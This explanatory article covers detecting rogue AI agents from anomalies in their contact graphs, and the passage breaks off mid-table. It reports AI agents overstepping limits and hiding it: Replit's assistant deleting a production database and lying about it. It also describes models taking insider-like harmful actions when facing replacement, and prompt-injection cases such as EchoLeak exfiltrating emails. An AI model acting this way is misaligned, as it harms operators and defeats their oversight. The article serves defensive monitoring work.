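# Detecting rogue AI agents from unusual patterns of contact

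## What is an interaction graph, and what counts as a deviation from it?

In contact-based detection of rogue AI agents, an organisation records whom and what each of its AI agents communicates with, learns the normal pattern, and investigates departures from it. An AI agent is a language model that uses tools and messages to complete a task with little step-by-step direction. A rogue agent acts against its operator's intentions, either because an outsider has taken it over or because its training gave it dispositions the operator didn't want.

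The idea comes from computer security. In 1987, Dorothy Denning proposed that breaking into a computer involves using it abnormally, so a program could catch intruders by checking for abnormal use. Gates and Taylor (2006) credit her paper with starting a line of research, but devote most of *Challenging the Anomaly Detection Paradigm* to questioning her premise.

A language model by itself only produces text. Developers make it an agent by adding software that turns some of that text into actions, such as a database query or an email. *A Survey on AgentOps* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes how this works under the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. The software puts a description of each available tool into the model's instructions. The model picks one and writes a structured request, a server runs the tool, and the result comes back as input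 for the model's next step. Each request passes through ordinary software, which can log it.

Many companies run agents in teams. *Skynet* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a planner agent splits a user's request into subtasks, hands them to specialised worker agents and assembles the results. The agents do this by exchanging messages, and an error in an early message tends to carry forward because later agents take that message as input.

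### A small company's graph

An interaction graph is a record of contacts in which the nodes are agents, people, tools and services, and the edges are the messages or calls between them. *SentinelAgent* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives each edge a direction and a timestamp, and attaches the content of the message or the details of the tool call.

Suppose a company runs two agents. The purchasing agent looks up prices in a supplier catalogue, asks a human manager to approve each order, and passes approved orders to the ledger agent, which keeps the accounts. The ledger agent also runs the monthly payroll, for which it needs the personnel database. A few months of records might boil down to this:

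| From | To | About | Usual volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchasing agent | Supplier catalogue | Prices and stock | 40 queries a day |
| Purchasing agent | Manager | Orders awaiting approval | 3 requests a day |
| Manager | Purchasing agent | Approvals and refusals | 3 replies a day |
| Purchasing agent | Ledger agent | Approved orders | 3 messages a day |
| Ledger agent | Personnel database | Salaries | 1 query a month |

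The missing edge from the purchasing agent to the personnel database could mean that the company forbids the contact, or only that the agent has never had a reason to make it. He et al. therefore keep two graphs, a static one of every contact that the system's configuration allows and a dynamic one of the contacts that actually occur. They add that in practice systems often fail to enforce permissions on tools. Where permissions are tightly enforced, a forbidden query fails and no statistics are needed to stop it. A baseline, meaning a statistical model of an agent's normal contacts and topics, is useful for detecting things that the agent is able to do but doesn't normally do.

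Commercial versions of the graph already exist. When Microsoft (2025) launched Agent 365, it promised "a complete map of connections among agents, users, and resources". Microsoft's documentation describes one view that shows a single agent with up to 50 of its users and 50 of its tools over the past 7 or 30 days, with thicker lines for heavier traffic. Administrators can see who is in contact with the agent and how much, but not what the contact is about.

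### Three kinds of deviation

In *Graph-based Anomaly Detection and Description*, Akoglu, Tong and Koutra (2014) define a graph anomaly as a node, an edge or a larger piece of the graph that is rare and differs significantly from most of the others. They concede that such general definitions are vague and become meaningful only in a particular application. Three kinds of deviation matter for agents' contacts.

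One kind of deviation is a **new contact**, such as the purchasing agent querying the personnel database for the first time. This adds an edge to the graph, and a list of past edges is enough to detect it. In *Agentic Security*, Sotiropoulos (2026) advises operators to monitor their agents for "new communication partners", among other signs. (Sotiropoulos co-leads a list of the top ten risks from AI agents at OWASP, a body that publishes security guidance.) But first contacts can also be innocent, as happens whenever the company signs up a supplier with its own ordering service.

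**An unusual volume or order of contacts.** The purchasing agent might send the catalogue 900 queries in a day. Gates and Taylor call a behaviour anomalous when it strays too far from the baseline. They let the user decide how far is too far, and give the example of two standard deviations, a standard deviation being a measure of ordinary day-to-day spread. If the agent's daily queries average 40 with a standard deviation of 6, anything above 52 would count. An unusual order is subtler, because every edge and every count can be normal. For example, the agent normally asks the manager, waits for the reply and then writes to the ledger agent, but one day it writes to the ledger agent before the manager has answered. Timing can matter too. The ledger agent's payroll query is routine at the end of the month but would be odd on the 12th. Ekle and Eberle (2024), in *Anomaly Detection in Dynamic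 Graphs*, call this a contextual anomaly, an event that is strange only given its circumstances.

An agent can deviate by contacting a familiar party about an unfamiliar subject. For example, the purchasing agent might send the ledger agent its usual three messages but use one to ask for the staff's bank details. The parties, volume and order all match the baseline, so a detector needs the content of the message, or at least a label for its topic, to notice the deviation.

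He and colleagues built an example of this last kind using an email assistant in which one agent sorts incoming mail, another summarises it and a third answers it. A stranger wrote in, described the matter as unimportant, and asked what the user was doing right then. The sorting agent marked the email as low priority but in need of a calendar check. The answering agent checked the calendar and told the stranger that the user was busy with his wife's dinner until later in the evening. An innocent question about a meeting takes the same route through the same agents and tools, so a log of who contacted whom would have looked ordinary. The monitor that He and colleagues built therefore also checks what the messages and tool requests contain.

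### Compromised agents and misaligned agents

In the oldest definition that Akoglu and colleagues cite, from 1980, Douglas Hawkins described an outlier as an observation so different from the others that one suspects a different mechanism produced it. This definition fits one kind of rogue agent much better than the other.

A compromised agent behaved as intended until an outsider took control of it or fed it hostile instructions. The most common route is prompt injection, in which the attacker places instructions in text that the agent will read. Sotiropoulos gives the example of EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft's Copilot assistant. In the variant he describes, the attacker sends an email containing hidden instructions. When the user later asks for a summary of the thread, the assistant gathers earlier emails and attachments and sends them out of the company. This is literally a "different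 mechanism", because the agent is now carrying out someone else's instructions. In the example company, a doctored catalogue entry could hijack the purchasing agent in the same way, and the query to the personnel database would be the visible result.

A misaligned agent is one whose trained dispositions lead it to act against its operator's intentions, and it may have done so from the start. Suppose the purchasing agent has steered orders towards one supplier since it was installed, for reasons that nobody at the company chose. This month's contacts look like last month's because the same mechanism produced both, and a baseline learned from those records will include the favouritism as normal.

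Some misaligned agents would still show a change. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) summarises experiments by Lynch and colleagues in simulated companies, where models with access to sensitive information sometimes took harmful actions like those of human insiders. They did so when their goals conflicted with the company's or when they faced replacement. An agent like that could have an unremarkable record until the conflict and then start behaving differently. But its behaviour might not change, and a change might not show up in its contacts.

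Security writers do not use the word "rogue" consistently. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) lists goal hijacking and rogue agents as separate risks, and associates rogue agents with misalignment, concealment and self-directed action. In slides from the following month, Sotiropoulos applies the word to an agent that is either misaligned or compromised. The broader sense suits detection better, since an operator who sees the purchasing agent open the personnel database cannot yet tell whether it is misaligned or compromised.

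### Unusual is not the same as harmful

A baseline measures how unusual a contact is. The operator wants to know whether it does harm, and these come apart in both directions.

Suppose the manager asks the purchasing agent to check whether everyone who approved orders last year still works at the company. The agent opens the personnel database for the first time. This is about as clear a deviation as the example graph allows, but the agent is doing its job. Computer networks constantly produce such cases. Gates and Taylor cite a 1990 study that traced the anomalies on one computer science department's network to a broadcast storm, a malfunctioning machine, a new protocol and a graduate student's project, none of which was an attack. They count only four of the eight classes of traffic anomaly in a 2005 study as potentially malicious. Sometimes harmless and harmful cases look identical from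 outside. Bellovin and Matsuzaki point out in *Anomaly Detection* that a flood of incoming traffic can be a scheduled security update or an attempt to take the network down.

Interactions can be harmful without being unusual. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, describe a customer who receives credits from several service agents in turn. Each agent stays within its own approval limit, but the credits together exceed the company's cap on compensation. Each interaction is routine, since the agents deal with customers and issue permitted payments all day. If customers often come back for a second credit, the pattern will also be common in the records, and the baseline will treat it as normal. Ma and colleagues therefore log an irregular step, such as a skipped check, separately from an actual breach of a company rule.

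What counts as harm depends on policy, so data about contacts alone can't settle it. Gates and Taylor give the example of file-sharing traffic, which a military site may treat as malicious and a university as normal. A detector can therefore only flag cases for someone to judge.

### Measuring a detector

An anomaly score measures how unlikely an observed contact or pattern is under the baseline. Suppose the company scores the purchasing agent's contacts on each of ten days, and an investigation later finds that an attacker was steering the agent on two of those days.

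| Day | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 90 | 75 | 60 | 55 | 40 | 35 | 30 | 20 | 15 | 10 |
| Finding | bad | harmless | harmless | bad | harmless | harmless | harmless | harmless | harmless | harmless |

If the detector raises an alert for every score above 50, it flags days A to D. The *detection rate* is the share of bad cases that it flags, here two out of two, or 100%. The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless cases that it flags, here two out of eight, or 25%. *Precision* is the share of alerts that are for bad cases, here two out of four, or 50%. Raising the threshold to 70 leaves only A and B flagged. This halves the false positive rate to 12.5%, but it also halves the detection rate to 50%, and precision stays at 50%.

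*AUC* summarizes the scores without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a random bad case scores above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two bad days and eight harmless ones make 16 pairs. Day A outscores all eight harmless days and day D outscores six of them, so the AUC is 14/16, or 0.875. This is fairly high, even though half of the detector's alerts are wrong at both thresholds above. The example is also generous because a fifth of its days are bad. Precision falls as bad cases get rarer, even if the other three measures stay the same.

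Where to put the threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Akoglu and colleagues contrast telling a cancer patient that nothing is wrong, which can be fatal, with treating an honest customer as a fraudster, which may drive the customer away. Zhang and colleagues use the common method of first choosing an acceptable false positive rate. If that rate is 1%, the threshold is the score that 99% of known harmless cases fall below.

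The meaning of a false alarm rate also depends on what counts as a "case". Gates and Taylor complain about a network detector with a 99% detection rate and a 4% false alarm rate, because they could not tell whether the 4% referred to packets, sessions or something else. For the example company, 4% of days would be roughly one false alarm a month, while 4% of the 49 or so messages and queries that the agents and the manager exchange each day would be about two false alarms a day.

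### Why use contact records at all?

Interaction graphs are appealing partly because they take little extra work to build. Zhang and colleagues' detector runs on records that agent platforms already keep for telemetry, debugging and compliance, and it requires no change to the agents, their tools or the underlying models. It also doesn't need access to a model's internals, which a company that rents its model from a vendor usually cannot get. Similarly, He and colleagues stress that their method works with agents whose internals the operator cannot inspect.

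Contact records also do not depend on the agent's own account. Sotiropoulos's example of a rogue agent is Replit's coding assistant, which invented a maintenance task for itself and deleted a production database. According to Replit's chief executive, it then "hid it and lied about it". A log of tool calls would contain the delete command regardless of what the agent wrote afterwards. SC Media's *OWASP guides defenders on the new risks posed by AI agents* describes a harder case, in which a rogue agent deceives people while each of its actions looks legitimate. The log is accurate in that case, but no single entry shows that the agent is rogue, so any evidence has to come from the pattern across entries.

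This independence is only partial, because both Zhang and colleagues and He and colleagues feed their detectors the agents' written reasoning along with the contacts, and that reasoning is the agent's own account. The logs also have to be sound. Zhang and colleagues assume that an attacker can neither forge an agent's identity nor tamper with the records. If the logs are sound, a graph may be harder to fake than other evidence, as Akoglu and colleagues suggest. A fraudster can fake a login time or a location, but cannot see the whole network and so struggles to blend into it. They were writing about human fraudsters, but an agent that sees only its own messages is in much the same position.

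Operators mostly lack the baseline they need to detect slow changes in an agent's behaviour. The baseline must be a model of that behaviour that persists across sessions, and according to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), current frameworks for deploying agents do not maintain one.

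## How does a detector learn normal contacts and score unusual ones?

The simplest baseline is a tally of past contacts. Suppose the example company adds a third agent to process invoices. The new agent could contact any of 20 agents, people, tools and services. In its first few weeks it sends 200 messages, of which 150 go to the ledger agent, 48 to the supplier catalogue and 2 to the personnel database. It never contacts the other 17.

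The obvious estimate of a contact's probability is its share of past messages. But this makes every unused contact impossible, which is wrong, since agents do sometimes contact new parties for good reasons. The usual repair, add-one smoothing, is to count one imaginary message to each possible contact:

P(contact) = (past messages to the contact + 1) ÷ (all past messages + number of possible contacts)

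For the invoice agent, the denominator is 200 + 20 = 220. The anomaly score is the contact's *surprise*, −log₂ P, measured in bits, so each extra bit means the contact is half as probable.

| Contact | Past messages | Probability | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ledger agent | 150 | 151/220 | 0.5 bits |
| Supplier catalogue | 48 | 49/220 | 2.2 bits |
| Personnel database | 2 | 3/220 | 6.2 bits |
| Any one unused contact | 0 | 1/220 | 7.8 bits |

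The formula assumes that each message is an independent draw from one fixed set of probabilities. It does not account for the time of day, the order of the messages or what other agents are doing.

The score is also sensitive to the number of imaginary messages. With one per contact, the 17 unused contacts have a combined probability of 17/220, so about one message in 13 should go to a new contact. But only three of the agent's 200 recorded messages were first contacts. With a tenth of an imaginary message per contact, the combined probability drops below 1% and the surprise of an unused contact rises from 7.8 to 11 bits.

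Some statisticians let the probability of a new contact depend on the agent's past contacts. *Bayesian Models Applied to Cyber Security Anomaly Detection Problems* (2020) reviews one such model, the Pitman–Yor process, which has a strength parameter θ and a discount parameter σ. The probability that the next contact is new is (θ + σ × distinct contacts so far) ÷ (θ + messages so far). With θ = 1 and σ = 0.5, after 200 messages this is 1.2% for the invoice agent, which has used three contacts, and 10.4% for a research agent that has used 40. So a new contact is less surprising from an agent that often makes them.

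A detector can also fit a separate model to each recipient and score how unusual each sender is, as Heard and Rubin-Delanchy do in *Network-wide anomaly detection via the Dirichlet process*. A model of the personnel database, for example, would describe which agents normally query it.

### From single messages to a score for the agent

Adding up surprise over a day doesn't work well by itself, because twenty routine messages to the ledger agent total 10.9 bits, more than a single message to an unused contact. Many detectors therefore convert each message to a p-value, the probability under the baseline of a message at least as unusual. For a message to an unused contact, the p-value is 17/220, or 7.7%, because all 17 unused contacts are equally unusual.

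The detector then combines the p-values for each sender and ranks the senders. Fisher's method, a standard way to combine p-values, adds up their logarithms and compares the total with what chance would produce. A single message with a p-value of 0.08 is unremarkable, but if all five of a sender's messages have that p-value, the combined p-value is about 0.005, assuming the messages are independent. Messages often aren't independent, because one unusual task can make an agent send five unusual messages.

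A detector can score the volume of messages in a similar way. *Bayesian anomaly detection methods for social networks* (2010) models the contacts between each pair as a simple counting process and computes a p-value for each new count. Suppose the purchasing agent sends the ledger agent an average of three messages a day. If these arrive independently at a steady rate, the probability of ten or more in a day is about 0.001, which is the p-value for a count of ten. Real traffic tends to come in bursts, so the true probability is probably higher.

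### Adding the topic

To catch a message to a familiar party about an unfamiliar subject, the score needs a second term:

Surprise = −log₂ P(contact) − log₂ P(topic given the contact)

Suppose the company sorts messages into ten topics. Of the invoice agent's 150 messages to the ledger agent, 148 were about invoices, 2 were about corrections and none were about bank details. Add-one smoothing gives invoices a probability of 149/160 and bank details 1/160. A routine invoice message then scores about 0.6 bits, 0.5 for the contact and 0.1 for the topic. A message about bank details scores about 7.9 bits, 0.5 for the contact and 7.3 for the topic, which is close to the score of an unused contact in the model without topics.

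This version scores every topic the same for a new contact. With no history, each topic gets a probability of 1/10 and adds 3.3 bits, whether it is invoices or bank details. A better model would use how often the agent raises the topic with anyone.

Using topics also requires someone to define them. A detector can instead convert each message to a vector of numbers that represents its meaning and measure how far it lies from normal messages. *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares each agent's message with the average of the current conversation, because normal content changes from task to task.

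### Bursts in a neighbourhood

Some events spread over several contacts, none of which is odd enough on its own to trigger an alert. A detector can look for such events by measuring activity in many small regions of the graph and taking the largest value, called a *scan statistic*. *Scan Statistics on Enron Graphs* (Priebe, Conroy and colleagues, 2005) applied the idea to emails from Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001.

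Wang, Tang and colleagues (2013) describe the calculation in *Locality statistics for anomaly detection in time series of graphs*. For each node, the detector counts the edges among the node and its neighbours in the current period, subtracts the node's average count over recent periods, and divides by the standard deviation. The scan statistic is the largest result for any node.

Dividing by each node's own variation keeps busy nodes from hiding unusual activity at quiet ones. Suppose a quiet agent's neighbourhood had 10, 12, 11, 9 and 13 edges in the past five weeks and has 20 this week. The average was 11 and the standard deviation 1.6, so this week scores 5.7. A planner agent's neighbourhood had 100, 104, 96, 102 and 98 edges and now has 103, which scores 0.9. The quiet agent therefore has the highest standardised score, even though the planner's neighbourhood has more edges.

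Wang, Tang and colleagues also analyse a variant that takes a node's current neighbours and counts the edges among them in earlier periods. If an agent swaps its usual partners for an equally talkative set of strangers, the ordinary count might barely change, but the variant can detect the swap.

Both versions assume the graph behaved consistently before the change. They are also designed for groups of contacts, so a single stray query to the personnel database would hardly affect them.

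The right region to scan depends on the attack, and isn't always a neighbourhood. In the dissertation *Scan statistics for the online detection of locally anomalous subgraphs*, Neil (2011) looked for two shapes that hackers had produced on the network of Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. (Neil, Hash and colleagues (2013) published a journal article under the same title.) A *star* consists of all the edges leading out of one node. An intruder makes one by trying every machine within reach. A *path* is a chain of edges, here three, and fits lateral movement, which means hopping from one machine to the next. A prompt injection that spreads from agent to agent would also trace a path.

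Neil modelled each edge as switching between inactive and active periods, and learned the usual rate of switching from 30 days of records. For each half-hour window, the detector compares how well two explanations fit the traffic. One keeps the historic rates and the other allows raised activity:

Score = −2 × log(likelihood at historic rates ÷ best likelihood with raised activity)

A shape's score is the sum of its edges' scores. Longer shapes have larger totals because they have more edges, so Neil converted the totals to p-values before comparing them.

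The choice of shape made a large difference in simulations. Neil planted an anomaly of 11 edges, a path with a few extra edges branching off. The path scan recovered 79% of it on average but flagged about 3,400 edges, while the star scan recovered 19% and flagged only 62. An analyst using the path scan would still have to find the anomalous edges among those 3,400. To help with this, Neil coloured each edge by the number of flagged paths that ran through it.

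Scanning also involves many tests. The Los Alamos network had roughly 300 million three-edge paths in a half-hour window. Even with accurate p-values, a threshold of one in a million would flag about 300 paths in every window by chance. *Calibrated Nonparametric Scan Statistics for Anomalous Pattern Detection in Graphs* (2022) shows that an established family of scan statistics failed to correct for this kind of search, which made real anomalies harder to find.

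### The shape of a neighbourhood

Instead of comparing a node with its own past, a detector can compare it with other nodes at the same moment. Akoglu, McGlohon and Faloutsos (2010), in *oddball*, did this with a method called OddBall. For each node it takes the *egonet*, which consists of the node, its neighbours and all the edges among them, and records a few features:

- the number of neighbours
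- the number of edges
- the total weight of the edges, such as the number of messages
- the principal eigenvalue of the egonet's weighted adjacency matrix, which helps to show whether one heavy edge dominates

In many real graphs, pairs of these features roughly follow power laws. The number of edges, for instance, grows as the number of neighbours raised to some power between 1 and 2. OddBall fits the curve and scores each node by its distance from it:

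Score = (larger of actual and expected ÷ smaller of the two) × log(|actual − expected| + 1)

If the fitted power is 1.2, a node with 10 neighbours should have about 16 edges in its egonet. If none of the neighbours are in contact with each other, the egonet is a star with 10 edges, and the score is 3.0 using natural logarithms. If all the neighbours are in contact with each other, the egonet is a clique with 55 edges, and the score is 12.8.

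OddBall needs no history, so it can score an agent on its first day. But it needs enough nodes to fit a curve, and a company with a dozen agents may not have them. It also assumes that nodes should follow a common pattern. A planner that hands out work to agents who never talk to each other forms a star by design, so it would look odd every day even when it was working as intended.

### Predicting contacts from the rest of the graph

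The tally gives all 17 of the invoice agent's unused contacts the same score, 7.8 bits. One might be a new supplier's ordering service, which the purchasing agent already uses, and another might be the payroll provider. A person would find contact with the payroll provider much stranger. *Link prediction* is meant to distinguish such cases by using everyone's contacts to estimate how likely each missing edge is.

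Sanna Passino, Turcotte and Heard (2020), in *Graph link prediction in computer networks using Poisson matrix factorisation*, give each user and each computer a short list of non-negative numbers. These are hidden features that the model learns from the record of who connected to what. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products gives a rate, and then:

P(at least one contact) = 1 − exp(−rate)

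In a version with two features, one happens to be high for purchasing and the other for staff matters. The invoice agent has the values (1.0, 0.05), the ordering service (1.5, 0) and the payroll provider (0.01, 0.8). The invoice agent's rate of contact with the ordering service is 1.5, which means a 78% chance of a contact during the period. Its rate with the payroll provider is 0.05, which means a 5% chance. The agent has contacted neither before, but the surprise is 0.4 bits for a contact with the ordering service and 4.4 bits for one with the payroll provider.

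The underlying assumption is that nodes with similar past contacts will make similar contacts in future, which doesn't help with a node that has no past contacts. Sanna Passino and colleagues therefore added known labels, such as a user's job title and a computer's location, and let the model learn how often each pair of labels occurs together.

The model was tested on Los Alamos login records by checking whether it ranked links that later appeared above pairs that stayed unconnected. For links between users and the computers they logged in from, the labels raised the AUC on previously unseen links from 0.90 to 0.95, and from 0.73 to 0.93 for users new to the network. Job title was the most useful label for users. For links between users and the computers they connected to, the labels made almost no difference, apparently because a few popular machines accounted for most of the traffic.

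The same tests show that an overall score can be misleading, because most links are repeats and repeats are easy to predict. Non-negative matrix factorisation, a rival method, reached an AUC of 0.94 on all links from users to destination computers, but only 0.62 on links that had not occurred before. The Poisson model without labels scored 0.95 on those new links.

These figures measure how well the model predicts ordinary behaviour, not how well it detects attacks. About 15% of the user-to-destination links in the test period were new, and Sanna Passino and colleagues say that alerting on every new link would produce far more alerts each day than anyone could act on. A good predictor helps by recognising most new links as ordinary. Metelli and Heard (2019), in *On Bayesian new edge prediction and anomaly detection in computer networks*, likewise model which new links are likely to form,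 so that only the unlikely ones stand out.

Some versions let the expected rate of contact vary over time. Los Alamos staff could take every other Friday off, so Sanna Passino and colleagues built a seasonal model with separate rates for Monday to Thursday, weekends and the two kinds of Friday. This raised the AUC on new user-to-destination links from 0.87 to 0.89 but slightly lowered it on all links. The researchers suggest the drop occurred because splitting the records left too little data for each kind of day. An operator who sets separate baselines for an agent's activity at month-end and during the rest of the month would face the same trade-off.

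Another approach uses link prediction to estimate the probability of each edge, then looks for groups of unlikely edges. *Anomaly Detection in Large Scale Networks with Latent Space Models* (2019), for example, searches for small subgraphs in which every edge has a log probability of −10 or lower.

### Rebuilding the graph with a neural network

An *autoencoder* is a neural network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it. The compressed version can hold only limited information, so the network has to rely on regularities in the data. It rebuilds input that doesn't fit those regularities less accurately, and the size of the error is the anomaly score.

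Ding and colleagues introduced DOMINANT, a widely used autoencoder for graphs, in 2019. It takes as input a table of which nodes are in contact and a list of each node's attributes. For an agent, these might include its role, its tools and a vector representing the text of its messages. *A Comprehensive Survey on Graph Anomaly Detection with Deep Learning* (2021) describes DOMINANT as having an encoder and two decoders.

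The encoder is a graph neural network, which computes a vector for each node from its own attributes and those of its neighbours. Each layer takes a weighted average of a node's current vector and its neighbours' vectors, multiplies the result by learned weights, and sets negative values to zero. *GAD-NR* (2023) describes the encoder as having two such layers, so each node's final vector depends on nodes up to two steps away.

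One decoder rebuilds the edges. It multiplies the vectors of two nodes entry by entry, adds up the products and squeezes the total into a number between 0 and 1, the predicted chance of an edge. The other decoder rebuilds the attributes with a further graph layer. Training adjusts all the weights to make the total error small, and each node then gets a score:

Score = α × attribute error + (1 − α) × edge error

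Each error is the straight-line distance between the real values and the rebuilt ones, and α sets their relative importance.

Suppose an agent has four possible contacts and the network predicts edges of 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. If the agent contacts only the first two, the edge error is 0.26. If it also contacts the fourth, the error is 0.93. With an attribute error of 0.3 in both cases and α = 0.5, the scores are 0.28 and 0.62.

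All this assumes that normal nodes are easier to rebuild than abnormal ones. *Revisiting Graph Contrastive Learning for Anomaly Detection* (2023) says this is because normal nodes tend to be consistent with their neighbours. That makes sense in a social network where friends share interests. It's less obvious for agents, since agents on a team usually have different jobs, and an invoice agent has little in common with the catalogue it queries.

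Another objection, raised in *Anomaly Detection on Attributed Networks via Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* (2021), is that the network is trained to rebuild data rather than to find anomalies. A network with enough capacity could learn to rebuild the anomalies too. DOMINANT normally trains on the same graph it scores, so it depends on anomalies being rare.

### Peer groups

A new agent has no history, and even an established one may have too little for rare contacts. A peer group, meaning a set of agents with similar roles, can fill the gap. One way is to replace the uniform imaginary messages of add-one smoothing with messages that follow the peers' habits:

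P(contact) = (past messages to the contact + m × peers' share) ÷ (all past messages + m)

Here m is the total number of imaginary messages. Add-one smoothing is the special case where m is 20 and the peers use all 20 contacts equally.

Suppose that other invoice agents send 2% of their messages to a tax service and 0.01% to the payroll provider. With m = 20, this agent's first message to the tax service has a probability of 1 in 550, which gives a score of 9.1 bits. Its first message to the payroll provider scores 16.7 bits. On the agent's first day, the formula uses only its peers' records, and it gives more weight to the agent's own record as messages accumulate.

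Neil had to borrow data in a similar way. In the Los Alamos network, 55% of the roughly 559,000 edges averaged less than one active minute a day, which was too little activity to model each one individually, so Neil gave them shared parameters. Neil took these from the 1,000 busiest edges in that group, because parameters typical of the quietest edges would have made the detector oversensitive.

Peers are a useful standard only if they do the same job and don't share the fault. If the company runs ten copies of the invoice agent and the same doctored document misleads all ten, each will look normal compared with the others.

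### The learning period and the threshold

The length of the learning period affects the scores. With add-one smoothing and 20 possible contacts, an agent's first message to a new contact scores 4.9 bits after 10 messages, 7.8 bits after 200 and 11 bits after 2,000. A single threshold of 7 bits for every agent would therefore miss all the new contacts of an agent that has just started. P-values reduce this problem but don't remove it, because a new agent's baseline is uncertain.

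A longer record of contacts is not always better, because older entries may describe behaviour that has since changed. *Bayesian anomaly detection methods for social networks* fits one model to the whole record, but recommends this only for short or medium periods. For longer periods, it proposes fitting separate models to shorter blocks of time.

Another option is to let old data fade gradually, but this can go wrong too. Neil describes an earlier detector at Los Alamos that kept a moving average of traffic. To avoid repeated alarms on regular spikes, its designers made the average rise quickly and fall slowly. The average ended up near the height of the spikes, so the detector missed anything smaller between them. Its successor learned a separate pattern for each day of the week at ten-minute intervals. It also added up moderately odd readings over time, so a long run of them could raise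 an alarm even if none was extreme.

The alert threshold can be based on the scores of ordinary records, as in Zhang and colleagues' detector. Los Alamos National Laboratory describes this approach in a patent on detecting new edges.

After the 30-day learning period, Neil ran the detector on the next 10 days to set a threshold that would give one alarm a day. Neil merged alarms from consecutive windows on the same path, then used the tenth smallest p-value as the threshold. Over the following 20 days, the detector produced 38 alarms instead of the expected 20 or so, and Neil attributed this to the ageing of the models.

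Neil investigated one of these alarms in detail. A computer's network address had passed to a new user, whose machine checked for email every two minutes, whereas the previous user's machine had checked every fifteen. The detector had flagged a real but innocent change.

### Planted anomalies and natural ones

Comparing these methods is hard because few public graphs come with known anomalies, so researchers often plant some in an ordinary graph. *BOND* (Liu, Dou and colleagues, 2022) tested 14 detectors on three graphs with planted anomalies and six with natural ones, such as fraudulent accounts. None of the detectors trained on labelled examples.

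Liu and colleagues planted two types of anomaly. For *structural* anomalies, they picked random groups of nodes, connected every pair within each group, and then removed some of the edges at random. For *contextual* anomalies, they picked a node, drew a random sample of other nodes, and replaced the first node's attributes with those of the sampled node that differed from it most.

The table gives average AUC over a range of settings.

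| Graph | Anomalies | DOMINANT | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | Planted | 0.83 | 0.83 (AnomalyDAE, neural) |
| Amazon | Planted | 0.81 | 0.87 (AdONE, neural) |
| Flickr | Planted | 0.78 | 0.85 (DONE, neural) |
| Weibo | Natural | 0.85 | 0.99 (Radar and ANOMALOUS, matrix factorisation) |
| Reddit | Natural | 0.56 | 0.57 (LOF, ignores the graph) |
| Disney | Natural | 0.47 | 0.58 (isolation forest, ignores the graph) |
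| Books | Natural | 0.50 | 0.62 (AnomalyDAE, neural) |
| Enron | Natural | 0.73 | 0.81 (Radar and ANOMALOUS, matrix factorisation) |
| DGraph | Natural | Out of memory | 0.61 (isolation forest, ignores the graph) |

DOMINANT and related methods score fairly well on planted anomalies. But on four of the six graphs with natural anomalies, no method averaged above 0.62, and on three of those four, the best method did not use the graph structure. The Enron result is also uncertain because that graph has only five anomalies among 13,533 nodes.

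Weibo, a Chinese social network, is the exception because its anomalous accounts resemble the planted ones. They cluster together more than normal accounts and are much less similar to their neighbours, with an average similarity of 0.004 compared with 0.993 for normal accounts. On Reddit and DGraph, a financial network, anomalies have about the same clustering and similarity as normal accounts. People labelled them as anomalous using information that isn't in the graph's structure. Detectors trained on labelled examples did better, reaching 0.75 on Reddit and 0.79 on DGraph.

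Even with planted anomalies, each method tended to detect only one type well. An autoencoder that rebuilds only the attributes scored 0.89 on Cora's contextual anomalies and 0.53 on its structural ones. DOMINANT, which also rebuilds the edges, scored 0.72 on the contextual anomalies and 0.93 on the structural ones. Liu and colleagues write that no method reached 0.85 on both types, but in their results AnomalyDAE just reached it on Amazon, and DONE did on Flickr.

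An operator without labelled anomalies also has no direct way to tell which detector settings, such as the value of α, work. On Weibo, DOMINANT's AUC had a standard deviation of 0.15 across the settings that Liu and colleagues tried, so an operator may not be able to match a published best score in practice.

None of these graphs records AI agents, so the exact numbers don't apply to agent networks. The Disney graph, with 124 nodes, is the closest in size to a company's agent team, and most methods did no better than guessing on it. Liu and colleagues suspect that small graphs give neural networks too little data to learn what is normal.

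Researchers have largely kept the same method of planting anomalies. *Towards Multiple Missing Values-resistant Unsupervised Graph Anomaly Detection* (2025) uses four graphs with planted anomalies and three with natural ones. *Generalist Graph Anomaly Detection via Prototype-Based Distillation* (2026) plants equal numbers of the two types of anomaly in six graphs. The closest recent counterpart to BOND's comparison is *On the Effectiveness of Resampling for Supervised Graph Anomaly Detection* (2026), which separates eight data sets with observed anomalies from nine with planted ones. But it studies detectors that train on labelled anomalies, which an operator who has never caught a rogue agent does not have.

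Tests on graphs that change over time have a similar weakness. Where a data set has no known anomalies, *Online Test-Time Adaptation for Generalizable Dynamic Graph Anomaly Detection* (2026) creates them by linking previously unconnected nodes. This rewards a detector for telling arbitrary new links from ordinary ones. Someone who has taken over the purchasing agent would instead choose a database that holds something valuable, which other agents may well query every day.

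## How well has this caught human insiders and network intruders?

Denning (1987) proposed detecting intruders by profiling how each *subject*, such as a user, normally uses each *object*, such as a file. Software builds these profiles from the computer's audit records. Denning's model is not tied to any one computer system or type of intrusion, so in principle it could detect attacks that nobody had seen before.

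### Someone else at the keyboard

A *masquerader* uses another person's account. This is the human counterpart of a compromised agent, since the account stays the same while someone new controls it.

Schonlau, DuMouchel and colleagues (2001), in *Computer Intrusion*, collected 15,000 commands from each of about 70 Unix users. To protect privacy, they kept only the names of the commands, leaving out details such as which files people opened. They made 50 of the users targets and the other 20 masqueraders. The detectors learned each target's habits from the first 5,000 commands. The researchers divided the later commands into blocks of 100 and hid stretches of the masqueraders' commands among them. The 40 masquerades made up about 5% of the data, and the people running the detectors didn't know where they were.

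The test was deliberately hard, in that the masqueraders were ordinary users doing ordinary work. A detector had to tell one person's habits from another's without any obviously suspicious commands.

| Method | What it checks | Harmless blocks flagged | Masquerade blocks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniqueness | Commands that are new to the user and rare among others | 1.4% | 60.6% |
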